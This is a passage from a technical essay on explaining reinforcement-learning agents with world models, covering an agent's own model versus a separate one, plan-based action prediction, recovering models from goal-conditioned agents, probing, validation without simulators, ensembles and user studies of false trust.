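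The retraining is an obstacle without a simulator. The agents in the experiments trained for 600,000 to a million episodes in each environment, which is impractical with a real taxi. Training them in a learned model would let them exploit the model's errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller did. Retraining also produces a new agent, so the explanation shows what this type of agent would learn to do under different rules, not necessarily what the original network would do.

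The argument works best for explanations that depend on whether a rule exists, not on the size of a probability. For these explanations, the model must contain the rule and the user must be able to understand it. If the taxi always refuelled in time in the recordings, they don't show that an empty tank stops it. A model trained on them may have no fuel rule to remove, and the program would have to look for the reason elsewhere.

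## The agent's own model compared with a model trained for the explainer

A world model that lacks the fuel rule describes the taxi's environment badly. But if the taxi's agent plans its routes with that model, the missing rule may be why the taxi runs out of fuel.

A world model trained for the explainer stands in for the environment, so its errors can only make the explanation worse. If the agent is model-based, the explainer can instead use the model that the agent uses to choose its actions. This model describes what the agent expects, so its errors may be part of the true reason for an action.

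### An agent that expects an open door

Suppose a robot delivers parcels to a room it can reach in 10 steps through a door or in 25 steps along a corridor. The door was always open during training, but today it is locked. The robot goes to the door, can't get through, and turns back. It expected the door to be open only in the sense that its world model gave a high probability to getting through.

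A user asks why the robot went to the door. The explainer compares the two routes, as HXP would, using the predicate "the parcel arrives within 15 steps". In the robot's own model, the door route always meets this deadline and the corridor never does, so going to the door scores 1. In an accurate model of the building today, neither route meets the deadline, so going to the door scores 0.

Both scores are correct. The score of 1 shows why the robot chose the door, and the score of 0 shows that the choice didn't help. A user who saw only the 0 might conclude that the robot is bad at choosing routes, although it chose the best route according to its model. The model's prediction about the door needs fixing.

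An explainer who uses the robot's own model for both questions won't find this mistake, because that model predicts that the door route is faster. Similarly, the pictures that Singh and colleagues generate from an agent's own experience suit a user who asks why the agent acted as it did, but not one who asks what would really have happened.

### How directly a model shapes an action

The agent MuZero uses its model for every decision. It simulates many possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, then chooses the action that the search tried most often. According to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), MuZero's model simply learns to predict future rewards, values and actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that this model evaluates unseen policies poorly. The search partly compensates by favouring actions that the policy already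 rates as likely, for which the model is more accurate. MuZero's model is therefore a good source for what the agent expected from its own action, but a poor one for what would have happened if it had taken a very different action suggested by the user.

An agent can also learn how to use its model. In *Thinker*, by Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, the agent proposes alternative plans to a world model before it selects an action, and it learns for itself which plans are worth trying.

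DreamerV3's policy learns from simulated futures but does not simulate any when it acts. The world model keeps changing during training, so its current prediction about a door may differ from the earlier prediction that trained the policy to go there.

A model-free agent would also go to the door if the door was always open during its training, but it has no model that shows what it expected. An explainer could approximate its expectations by training a world model on the agent's old training data instead of on recent recordings. However, that model would show what the agent could have learned from the data, which may be more than it did learn.

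### Predicting the next five moves

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much an agent's plan reveals about what it will do, and compared plans with rollouts of the agent in a separately trained world model. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four target squares. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

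The researchers trained a neural network, the predictor, on two tasks. The first was to predict the agent's next five actions from the current state and action, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The second was to predict an event. The researchers painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and the predictor was trained to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps.

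They trained four kinds of agent. MuZero and Thinker plan with a world model. DRC has no world model but behaves as if it plans, for example by performing better when it has more time to compute. IMPALA is a model-free agent that shows no signs of planning. In addition to the state and action, the predictor could see part of each agent's internal computation:

- for MuZero, the simulated future that its search visited most often
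- for Thinker, all the futures it simulated before acting
- for DRC, its activations (the numbers inside its network) at each internal step
- for IMPALA, the activations of the last layer that processes the image.

With 50,000 training examples, the predictor correctly predicted all five of MuZero's next actions in 40% of cases without the plan and in 87% with it. Thinker's plans helped about as much. Predictions based on a perfect reading of MuZero's plan would still sometimes be wrong, because MuZero searches again at every step and may then choose a different action.

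The activations of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved the prediction of actions but didn't improve the prediction of events. Chung and colleagues think these agents may ignore the blue square because it doesn't affect the reward. The plans of MuZero and Thinker helped predict events, but the researchers had trained the world models to reproduce the whole image, including features that don't affect the reward. They also gave MuZero the type of world model designed for Thinker, so the result doesn't show that MuZero's usual model would keep track of the blue square.

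The experiment did not show whether DRC's activations contain a plan or just a more convenient description of the puzzle. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later found that a DRC agent does form plans in Sokoban, and that altering these plans can steer the agent. An agent without an explicit world model can therefore have predictions about its future that help explain its actions, although they are much harder to read than MuZero's.

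### Rollouts in a separate model

For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also trained a world model that the agents did not use. They ran each agent's policy in this model for five steps and gave the result to the predictor. One rollout was enough because both the policy and the model were deterministic.

The predictor did better with these rollouts than with the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The world model was so close to the real game that the simulated agent behaved almost exactly like the real one. The model also accurately predicted when the agent would reach the blue square. An explainer can therefore use a good enough model to predict the near future of an agent that has no readable plan.

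The comparison is not entirely fair, because the rollouts and the plans came from different agents, and some agents may be easier to predict. The researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker in this way. Either agent would have to plan five steps ahead at each of the five simulated steps, so the model would have to be accurate for ten steps instead of five.

They then made the world model worse in three ways.

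| Setting | What the researchers changed | Typical error in the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Cut the main part of the network from 128 channels to 32 | A box passes through a wall, and the blue square disappears |
| Random dynamics | Replaced the agent's action with no action 25% of the time, which a deterministic model can't represent | The agent's figure gradually fades |
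| Uncertain position | Displayed the agent up to one step from its true position | The agent's figure disappears completely |

Action-prediction accuracy generally fell less with the plans of MuZero and Thinker than with the rollouts of DRC and IMPALA. Results for event prediction were mixed, and accuracy sometimes fell less with the rollouts.

The researchers attribute the difference to what each approach requires of the model. A simulated agent chooses its actions from the predicted images. If a box passes through a wall in those images, the agent faces a puzzle that could never have occurred in its training, and it may act differently from the real agent. MuZero's search can produce a useful plan without predicted images, as long as the predicted rewards and values are good enough.

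The example of the locked door suggests another reason. When the robot's own model is wrong about the door, the same mistake affects both its plan and its action, so it plans to walk to the door and does. An error in a separate model doesn't affect the real agent, so the simulated agent and the real one behave differently. But the robot's own model also predicts that it will soon be in the next room, which is false. This fits the mixed results for events, because whether an event happens depends on the environment as well as on what the agent intends.

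These results come from one game and a horizon of five steps. In the degraded settings, the researchers trained only one agent of each kind, so chance differences between agents could matter. Random dynamics also made some loss of accuracy unavoidable. The probability that no action fails in five steps is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so even a perfect model could not always have predicted the agent's next five actions. The predictor also learned from many examples how to interpret faulty rollouts, such as ones with a fading figure. A person watching a single rollout has no such training and might be misled more easily.

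### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

An agent's choices may reveal a world model even if the agent has no explicit one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that can pursue many different goals. Such an agent is goal-conditioned, meaning its policy takes a goal as input along with the state. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

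The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities do not change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

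Suppose the frozen lake had no holes, so that the agent could always return to any square. We want to know p, the probability that it lands on square B when it steps right from square A. The method works as follows:

1. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can move up first, then step right from A ten times in total (returning to A after each attempt) and land on B at most k times. Or it can move down first, do the same, and land on B more than k times.
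2. We look only at its first move, which shows which of the two it is trying to achieve.
3. We raise k until the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k". We call this value k*.
4. We estimate p as (k* − ½)/10.

If p is 0.6, the probability of landing on B in more than five of ten attempts is 0.63, and the probability of landing there in more than six is 0.38. A perfect agent therefore switches at k = 6, which gives an estimate of 0.55. With 100 attempts, it switches at k = 60, and the estimate is 0.595. The estimate needs only the agent's first choice, so the agent never has to carry out the attempts.

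An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its success rate limits how far off it can be. Richens and colleagues prove that the method can estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201, with two subgoals for each attempt and one for the first move. If the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, δ is 0.1, and the estimate of a probability of 0.6 can be wrong by up to 0.05. To guarantee the order of the two close scores on the frozen lake, the model's error had to be below about 0.0037. By this formula, the agent would have to handle goals of depth about 39,000 to meet that limit, although a nearly perfect agent would need far fewer subgoals.

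The guarantee is weak for rare events. With the same depth and δ, the estimate of a probability of 0.01 can be wrong by about 0.01, so the method might miss the event completely. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent doesn't have to learn such transitions. An explainer might therefore miss a small risk of a serious accident.

### Why this does not yet help with ordinary agents

Most agents that explainers deal with learn a single task. The agent in the key-door grid, for example, receives a state but no goal, so we can't give it a choice between two artificial goals. Ordinary behaviour reveals much less, because an agent may act the same way at quite different probabilities, as in the detour on the frozen lake.

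Richens and colleagues also show that their result requires the agent to look ahead. If an agent optimises only what happens immediately after its first action, its policy may contain no information about any transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. For example, if all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good, whatever the transition probabilities are.

The assumption that the agent can always return excludes many real problems too. A robot that breaks a vase can't undo the damage, and a patient who dies can't return to an earlier condition. An explainer would also find it hard to check δ without a simulator, because δ compares the agent with the best possible one. Near the switching point, even a perfect agent succeeds only about half the time, so a 50% success rate there doesn't mean the agent is poor.

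Finally, the theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but, as Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent used this information to choose a particular action.

The experiment tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned a world model from up to 10,000 random steps, but the method used only the agent's choices. With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 for goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for depth 200, and was still 0.031 at depth 600. With only 500 steps, it stayed above 0.15 at every depth. The method worked even though the agents failed some goals completely, which violated the theorem's assumptions.

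The remaining error probably came from the agent's own model. After 500 random steps, the agent had tried each combination of state and action only about five times, so its model must have been rough. Asking about longer goals recovers that model more precisely but can't correct its errors.

Richens and colleagues show that their proof also works if the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same questions then recover the agent's expectations instead of the true probabilities, which is useful for explaining the robot at the locked door. If the robot could understand such goals, its choices would reveal that it still expects to get through the door. But the experiment used an agent that explicitly planned with a model, so it doesn't show how well this would work for a model-free agent.

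Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose actions at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent sees only in part. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. In the original proof, a goal with 100 attempts covers every possible order of successes and failures, about 10³⁰ sequences. The agent must still be able to pursue long sequences of subgoals on request, so the result doesn't extend to an agent that knows only one task.

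### Looking inside a world model

Researchers can also examine a network's activations directly. They often train a simple function, called a probe, to predict something understandable, such as the position of a ball, from the activations. If a linear probe succeeds, the information is present in an accessible form. An explainer can use probes to check whether a model represents the thing a user asks about.

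Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed the world models DIAMOND and IRIS. IRIS is a transformer that predicts 16 discrete tokens per frame. Zhang trained the probes on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong. The table shows the R² of the best linear probes for Breakout.

| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
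| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Both models make the ball's position much easier to read than the raw image does. The nearly perfect results for the paddle and the score are less informative, because a linear probe can read these from the pixels just as well. The probes explained less than 60% of the variation in the ball's vertical position, so an explainer should be cautious about using either model to say whether the paddle would have reached the ball in time. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, the best linear probes for the ball's position reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

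A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a variable can be easy to read from the activations even if it accounts for little of their variation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) recommends checking with interventions, in which researchers change the activations and see whether the network's output changes.

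Zhang did this with IRIS by shifting its activations along the probe's direction for each variable. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and shifts for the paddle had about 16 times as much effect as shifts for the ball. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses these representations. But the test measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the matching position. A large enough shift in almost any direction might change the predictions. A more useful test for an explainer would check whether shifting the model's representation of the ball to the left makes the ball appear further left in the next frame.

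Even then, a single-frame probe shows only what the model represents at that moment. It can locate the ball correctly even if the model predicts the wrong bounce. Zhang also notes that such probes may miss information about movement, and that both games are two-dimensional.

The same tools could test an explanation based on an agent's expectations. For the delivery robot, a researcher could train a probe to predict from the robot's activations whether the door is open, then check its output when the robot sets off towards the locked door. If the output is "open", the researcher could shift the activations towards "closed" and see whether the robot takes the corridor instead.

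## Checking explanations when no simulator is available

Probing the delivery robot's network could show that it predicted an open door, but not whether an explainer's own model correctly predicts what happens at doors. With a simulator, the explainer could run the same actions in the simulator and the model and compare the results. Without one, the explainer has only recordings, and has to keep some of them out of training to test the model.

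Holding out whole runs for testing is best, because neighbouring steps of a run are so similar that a model trained on one is barely tested by the next. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, split their recordings of a simulated four-legged robot by run and kept a tenth for testing.

### Replaying the recorded actions

The explainer starts the model at a recorded state, gives it the actions the agent took, and compares each prediction with the recording. A model with a memory first needs some recorded steps to fill that memory (32 in the robot experiment). Repeating this from many starting points gives an average error for each horizon (one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on).

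Testing a world model over only one horizon can be misleading. Zymla and colleagues compared a model trained mainly on 8-step rollouts with one trained on 32-step rollouts. The first model had a smaller error over 32 steps (0.274 against 0.314) but a larger error over 160 steps (0.458 against 0.429).

If the environment is random, the distance between the predicted and recorded states is a poor measure of error. Suppose the wind blows a drone one metre to the left or right with equal probability. A correct model samples left or right with equal probability, so it is 2 metres off half the time, and its mean squared error is 2. A model that always predicts the middle, where the drone never ends up, is 1 metre off every time, so its mean squared error is only 1. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn about this bias in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*. Scoring a model by the probability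 it gave to the recorded outcome avoids the problem, but many simulators and models don't output such probabilities.

An explainer can instead test the model's predictions of the event that the explanation is about. Among the cases where the model predicts a 70% chance that the agent will reach the goal within five steps, the agent should have reached it about 70% of the time. A model that always predicts the overall average would also pass this test, so the explainer should also check that the predictions are higher before successes than before failures.

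### Letting the policy choose

Next, the explainer starts the model at the same states but lets the policy choose the actions. This exposes errors that replaying recorded actions misses, such as a small shift that sends a simulated car round the wrong side of an obstacle. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the similar point that a controller that accurately imitates recorded actions may still fail to reach good states when it chooses its own actions.

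In a deterministic environment, the simulated actions should match the recorded ones, and the explainer can note the first step where they differ. In a random environment, even a perfect model will produce different runs, so it makes more sense to compare how often events happen. If the agent fell in 12% of the held-out runs, it should fall in about 12% of the rollouts from the same starting states. With 400 held-out runs, the recorded figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The recordings must come from the same version of the policy, because an older version may have fallen more often.

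### Recomputing the scores with several models

Finally, the explainer trains several models that pass these tests about equally well and computes the importance scores with each. This step comes from research on ordinary prediction models, where equally accurate models often give different importance scores to the same inputs. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) points out that the choice of which model to report can then determine the explanation without reducing accuracy. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that the set of good models changes when the data change slightly. The explainer should therefore train each world model on a different random sample of the runs and from different starting weights.

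Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four actions form six pairs, so if two models disagree about the order of only one pair, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), the importance ranking from the single best tree agreed fairly well with the ranking from 10,000 good trees on a diabetes dataset (τ = 0.71), but hardly at all on another dataset (τ = 0.02).

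### Actions missing from the recordings

A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong about an action the agent never took. Suppose the delivery robot turned left at a junction in all 5,000 recorded runs and arrived on time in 80% of them. Two models could reproduce this perfectly but predict different outcomes for turning right.

| | On time after left | On time after right | Importance of turning left |
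|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 80% | No data | Unknown |
| Model A | 80% | 90% | −0.1 |
| Model B | 80% | 10% | 0.7 |

Turning left was a slight mistake according to model A but decisive according to model B. The held-out runs can't show which model is right because the robot turned left in those too, and another 5,000 runs of the same policy wouldn't help. Nor can the error bound nε, because ε must also cover the model's error for turning right, which these runs don't measure. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states the same limit for methods that evaluate a new policy from logged data, which can't validate behaviour that the data don't support.

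*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) directly tested predictions about altered actions. Vakalis ran matched actions from the same starting states in a simulator and in learned models, then compared their effects five steps later. In a running task, three versions of one model represented the robot's current speed reasonably well (R² of 0.58 to 0.61). But their predictions of how the altered actions would change its speed had an R² between −6.3 and −3.4, far worse than predicting no effect. The method for reading speed from the models was imprecise, with an R² of only 0.13 to 0.20 for these effects even when applied to the real outcomes, but this can't account for such a large failure.

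The models' internal codes had changed in broadly the right direction, so a general comparison of predicted and real codes would have missed the problem. Five models of another type had an R² close to 0, so not every model fails as badly. Without a simulator, an explainer can repeat this test only if someone tries the altered actions in the real environment.

The explainer can at least count how often the recordings contain each alternative action in similar states. With 30 examples, an estimated success rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. With none, the prediction relies entirely on what the model has learned from other situations. The explainer can test such predictions by removing every right turn at another junction from the training data, retraining the model, and checking its predictions against the removed turns. A good result is some evidence that the model can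 also predict a right turn at the junction where none was recorded, but it may be less accurate there if the two junctions differ.

### Ensembles

The evidence for the following remedies comes from research on prediction, control and planning. It shows that they can improve predictions or agents' performance, but not that they make explanations more accurate.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. The models learn much the same thing where there are many recordings but may disagree where there are few, so disagreement is a warning sign. It measures missing knowledge, not randomness. If five models all predict that a door jams half the time, they agree, even though nobody can predict whether it will jam on the next attempt.

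Disagreement between models is least reliable as a warning of error when an explainer most needs it. In one of Vakalis's experiments, disagreement between five models had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their actual error when a policy trained for the task chose the actions. With random actions, the correlation was only 0.027, so disagreement was almost no help in identifying wrong predictions.

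Long rollouts can also make disagreement misleading. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models like DreamerV3's on four simulated robot tasks. In 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but quickly fell to its usual level, while the error in the robot's predicted position kept growing. The study found signs that the models' predictions drifted towards familiar situations, as if a stumbling robot had resumed its normal gait. The models also predicted too much reward. If this happened after an unusual action, an explainer would see the agent recover in the rollout and conclude that the action hardly mattered.

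Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* that a model may also make a confident prediction without evidence when a state and an action are each familiar but have never occurred together. Their model, LucidWM, estimates how much evidence supports each transition, converts this into a trust value of at most 1, and multiplies these values along the rollout. If each step has a trust of 0.95, trust in the rollout falls to about 0.36 after 20 steps. In one test, LucidWM raised an alarm before all 20 of a robot's falls, whereas the spread of the model's predictions gave no warning of any. Using trust to choose actions also cut the time to reach a goal in a navigation task from 362 steps to 190.

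LucidWM needs only one model, but it has to be trained this way from the start and works only with discrete codes. An ensemble of five separate models takes about five times as much computing, so comparing one action with four alternatives in Dreamer 4 would take about 65 hours instead of 13. Zymla and colleagues reduced the computing by having five small output networks share one memory network, although errors in the shared part can affect all five in the same way.

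### Short rollouts completed by a value estimate

A rollout that stops early has less time to drift. The explainer can run the model for k steps and use a value function, V, to estimate the rest of the return:

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹R_k + γᵏV(s_k)

Here V(s_k) is the expected return from the last simulated state if the agent keeps following its policy. The advantage, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, is that every rollout starts from a state the agent really visited, so the model never builds on its own predictions for more than k steps.

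*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training policies with rollouts of one to five steps in models that predict one step at a time. On most tasks, the policies did best with rollouts of one or two steps. Models that predicted a whole sequence at once accumulated less error.

But the value estimate can be wrong too. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) discusses short rollouts that end in states where training never directly corrected the value estimate, so the estimate there can be much too high. The paper prefers long rollouts that stop when uncertainty passes a threshold. Discounting then shrinks the error in the final value. At γ = 0.99, the final value is weighted at 95% after 5 steps and 37% after 100.

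Short rollouts have two further drawbacks for an explainer. They need a separate predictor in place of V to answer questions about anything other than the return. They also don't help with an untried action, because even the first prediction may be wrong.

### Training on the model's own predictions

In ordinary training, a world model receives a recorded state at every step, so it never learns to handle errors in its own predictions. Multi-step training feeds the model's predictions back in as inputs and trains it to reduce the error over the whole sequence.

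Early in training, long rollouts contain mostly errors and waste computing time. Zymla and colleagues therefore stopped each training rollout when disagreement within the ensemble passed a threshold, which let the rollouts grow longer as the model improved. The resulting model had an error of 0.389 over 160 steps, compared with 0.429 for the model always trained on 32-step rollouts, and used 72% fewer rollout steps in training. When tested over 32 steps, it didn't beat the model trained on 8-step rollouts.

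In a few example runs, Hierarchical Forcing, the training method in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, also produced visibly better images after 100 steps than simply feeding predictions back.

Multi-step training reduces drift along recorded action sequences. But both models of the junction could be trained this way and still predict different outcomes for turning right.

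### Trying the missing actions

The missing evidence can only come from collecting more data. Exploration methods such as Plan2Explore, which Wen and colleagues describe, reward an agent for going where an ensemble's predictions differ. An explainer can be more selective and try only the action the user asked about.

A few trials may be enough to distinguish model A from model B. If the robot turns right once and arrives on time, that result is nine times as likely under model A as under model B. Three on-time arrivals in a row are 729 times as likely. The true probability of arriving on time may lie between the two models' predictions, but even then the trials give more information about turning right than another thousand left turns would.

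*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes how new data can enlarge the region in which a model is reliable. A small unicycle robot collected data, and a program used the data to retrain a model ensemble and improved the robot's policy in the parts of the model with low uncertainty. After 11 minutes of real interaction, the robot clearly outperformed a conventional controller. The paper also reports a learned safety filter that made failures during exploration about a hundred times rarer than with a common alternative, though without a guarantee.

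Exploration takes time, and although a wrong turn in an empty building is harmless, an inferior dose of a drug can harm a patient.

### Intervals and refusing to explain

If nobody can collect more data, the explainer can give a range or decline to answer. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's intervals remain reliable as rollouts get longer, because one-step averages can hide the deterioration. A 90% interval should contain the outcome in about 90% of held-out cases at 1, 5 and 20 steps. If it does so at 5 steps but contains only 60% of outcomes at 20, the explainer shouldn't answer questions that need 20-step predictions.

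Frauenknecht and colleagues stop a rollout when the uncertainty of any single step, or the total uncertainty of all its steps, is too high. Both rules depend on an uncertainty estimate that may fail for unusual actions, so an explainer should also apply a fixed limit based on the held-out runs.

A cautious check withholds some correct answers. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) used learned models to rank 45 policies in each of two simulated robot tasks. The rankings agreed well with the true ones (τ = 0.962 and 0.800). Ariq and Ahmad then calculated intervals from real trials to confirm which policy was best. The intervals were correct more than 99% of the time, but they were so wide that even the largest number of trials settled only 13.2% of the choices in one task and none in the other. The study ranked whole policies by their returns, so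 its models might do less well at ranking states by importance.

### Five models and two states

Suppose a user asks whether the delivery robot's choice at the door or its choice at the junction mattered more in a run. The robot had two options at each place. Five models give the following importance scores, with two versions of the junction.

| Model | Door | Junction, both turns recorded | Junction, right turn never recorded |
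|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

If the recordings contain both turns, every model ranks the door first, by at least 0.27. With 1,000 rollouts per action, random variation would rarely change this difference by more than about 0.06. If the models also passed the held-out tests at the required horizon, and the recordings include both options at the door, the explainer can report that the door mattered more. Giving the ranges, 0.55 to 0.70 and 0.22 to 0.35, is better than giving a single score for each.

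If the robot never turned right, the average scores are 0.62 for the door and 0.52 for the junction, so the door still ranks first. But two of the five models rank the junction first, so the explainer should withhold the ranking. It can still tell the user that the door mattered and that the recordings don't show how much the junction did. The explainer could also offer a score that needs no world model, such as the gap between Q-values, as long as the user knows that it measures something different.

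Agreement alone wouldn't justify reporting the ranking, because five models that ordered the two states at random would all agree one time in 16. Models trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake, so if nobody has tried the right turn, the explainer should withhold the ranking even when all five agree.

### Testing explanations on people

People can't be expected to notice these errors, because a clear picture of a false alternative may look as convincing as a picture of a true one. A study that compares correct explanations with no explanation, but not with incorrect ones, can't show whether people trust the explanations because they are correct or just because they were given one.

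*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) includes a suitable comparison, although not for reinforcement learning. The task was to judge the size of a prediction model's error. Some answers came with a written explanation of the case, some with an explanation written for a different case, and some with no explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
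| For this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the matching explanations significantly raised confidence. The mismatched ones raised it by a little under two-thirds as much, a borderline result (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two effects on confidence was not significant. Without the mismatched explanations, the higher confidence could have looked like a benefit of accurate information.

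*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures the harm more directly. It defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those people judge correct. If someone judges 80 answers correct and 20 of them are wrong, false trust is 25%. In this experiment with answers from language models, false trust was lowest when people saw both the merits and the weaknesses of an answer.

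Studies of reinforcement-learning agents have often used other comparisons. Singh and colleagues compared showing people their pictures with giving no explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* compared causal explanations with simpler ones and with none. Participants predicted the agent's next action, earning two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", so that it was worthwhile to admit uncertainty. *GANterfactual-RL* found that its pictures helped people understand agents' strategies but didn't help them judge which agents deserved trust.

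A stronger study would randomly assign people to correct explanations, deliberately wrong ones or none. Researchers should run it where they have a simulator, so they know which explanations are wrong. The wrong explanations must be plausible, because people can easily dismiss a picture of an unrelated scene. In the coffee-making game, for example, if the agent failed because the stove was missing, the wrong picture could leave out the stove and add a harmless table. A badly trained world model could supply more wrong explanations, with the kinds of mistakes users would meet in practice.

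The researchers should then ask people to predict what the agent will do after a change and to rate how much they trust it. If people shown wrong pictures make worse predictions but report as much trust as people shown correct ones, the trust ratings are not evidence that the explanations are right.
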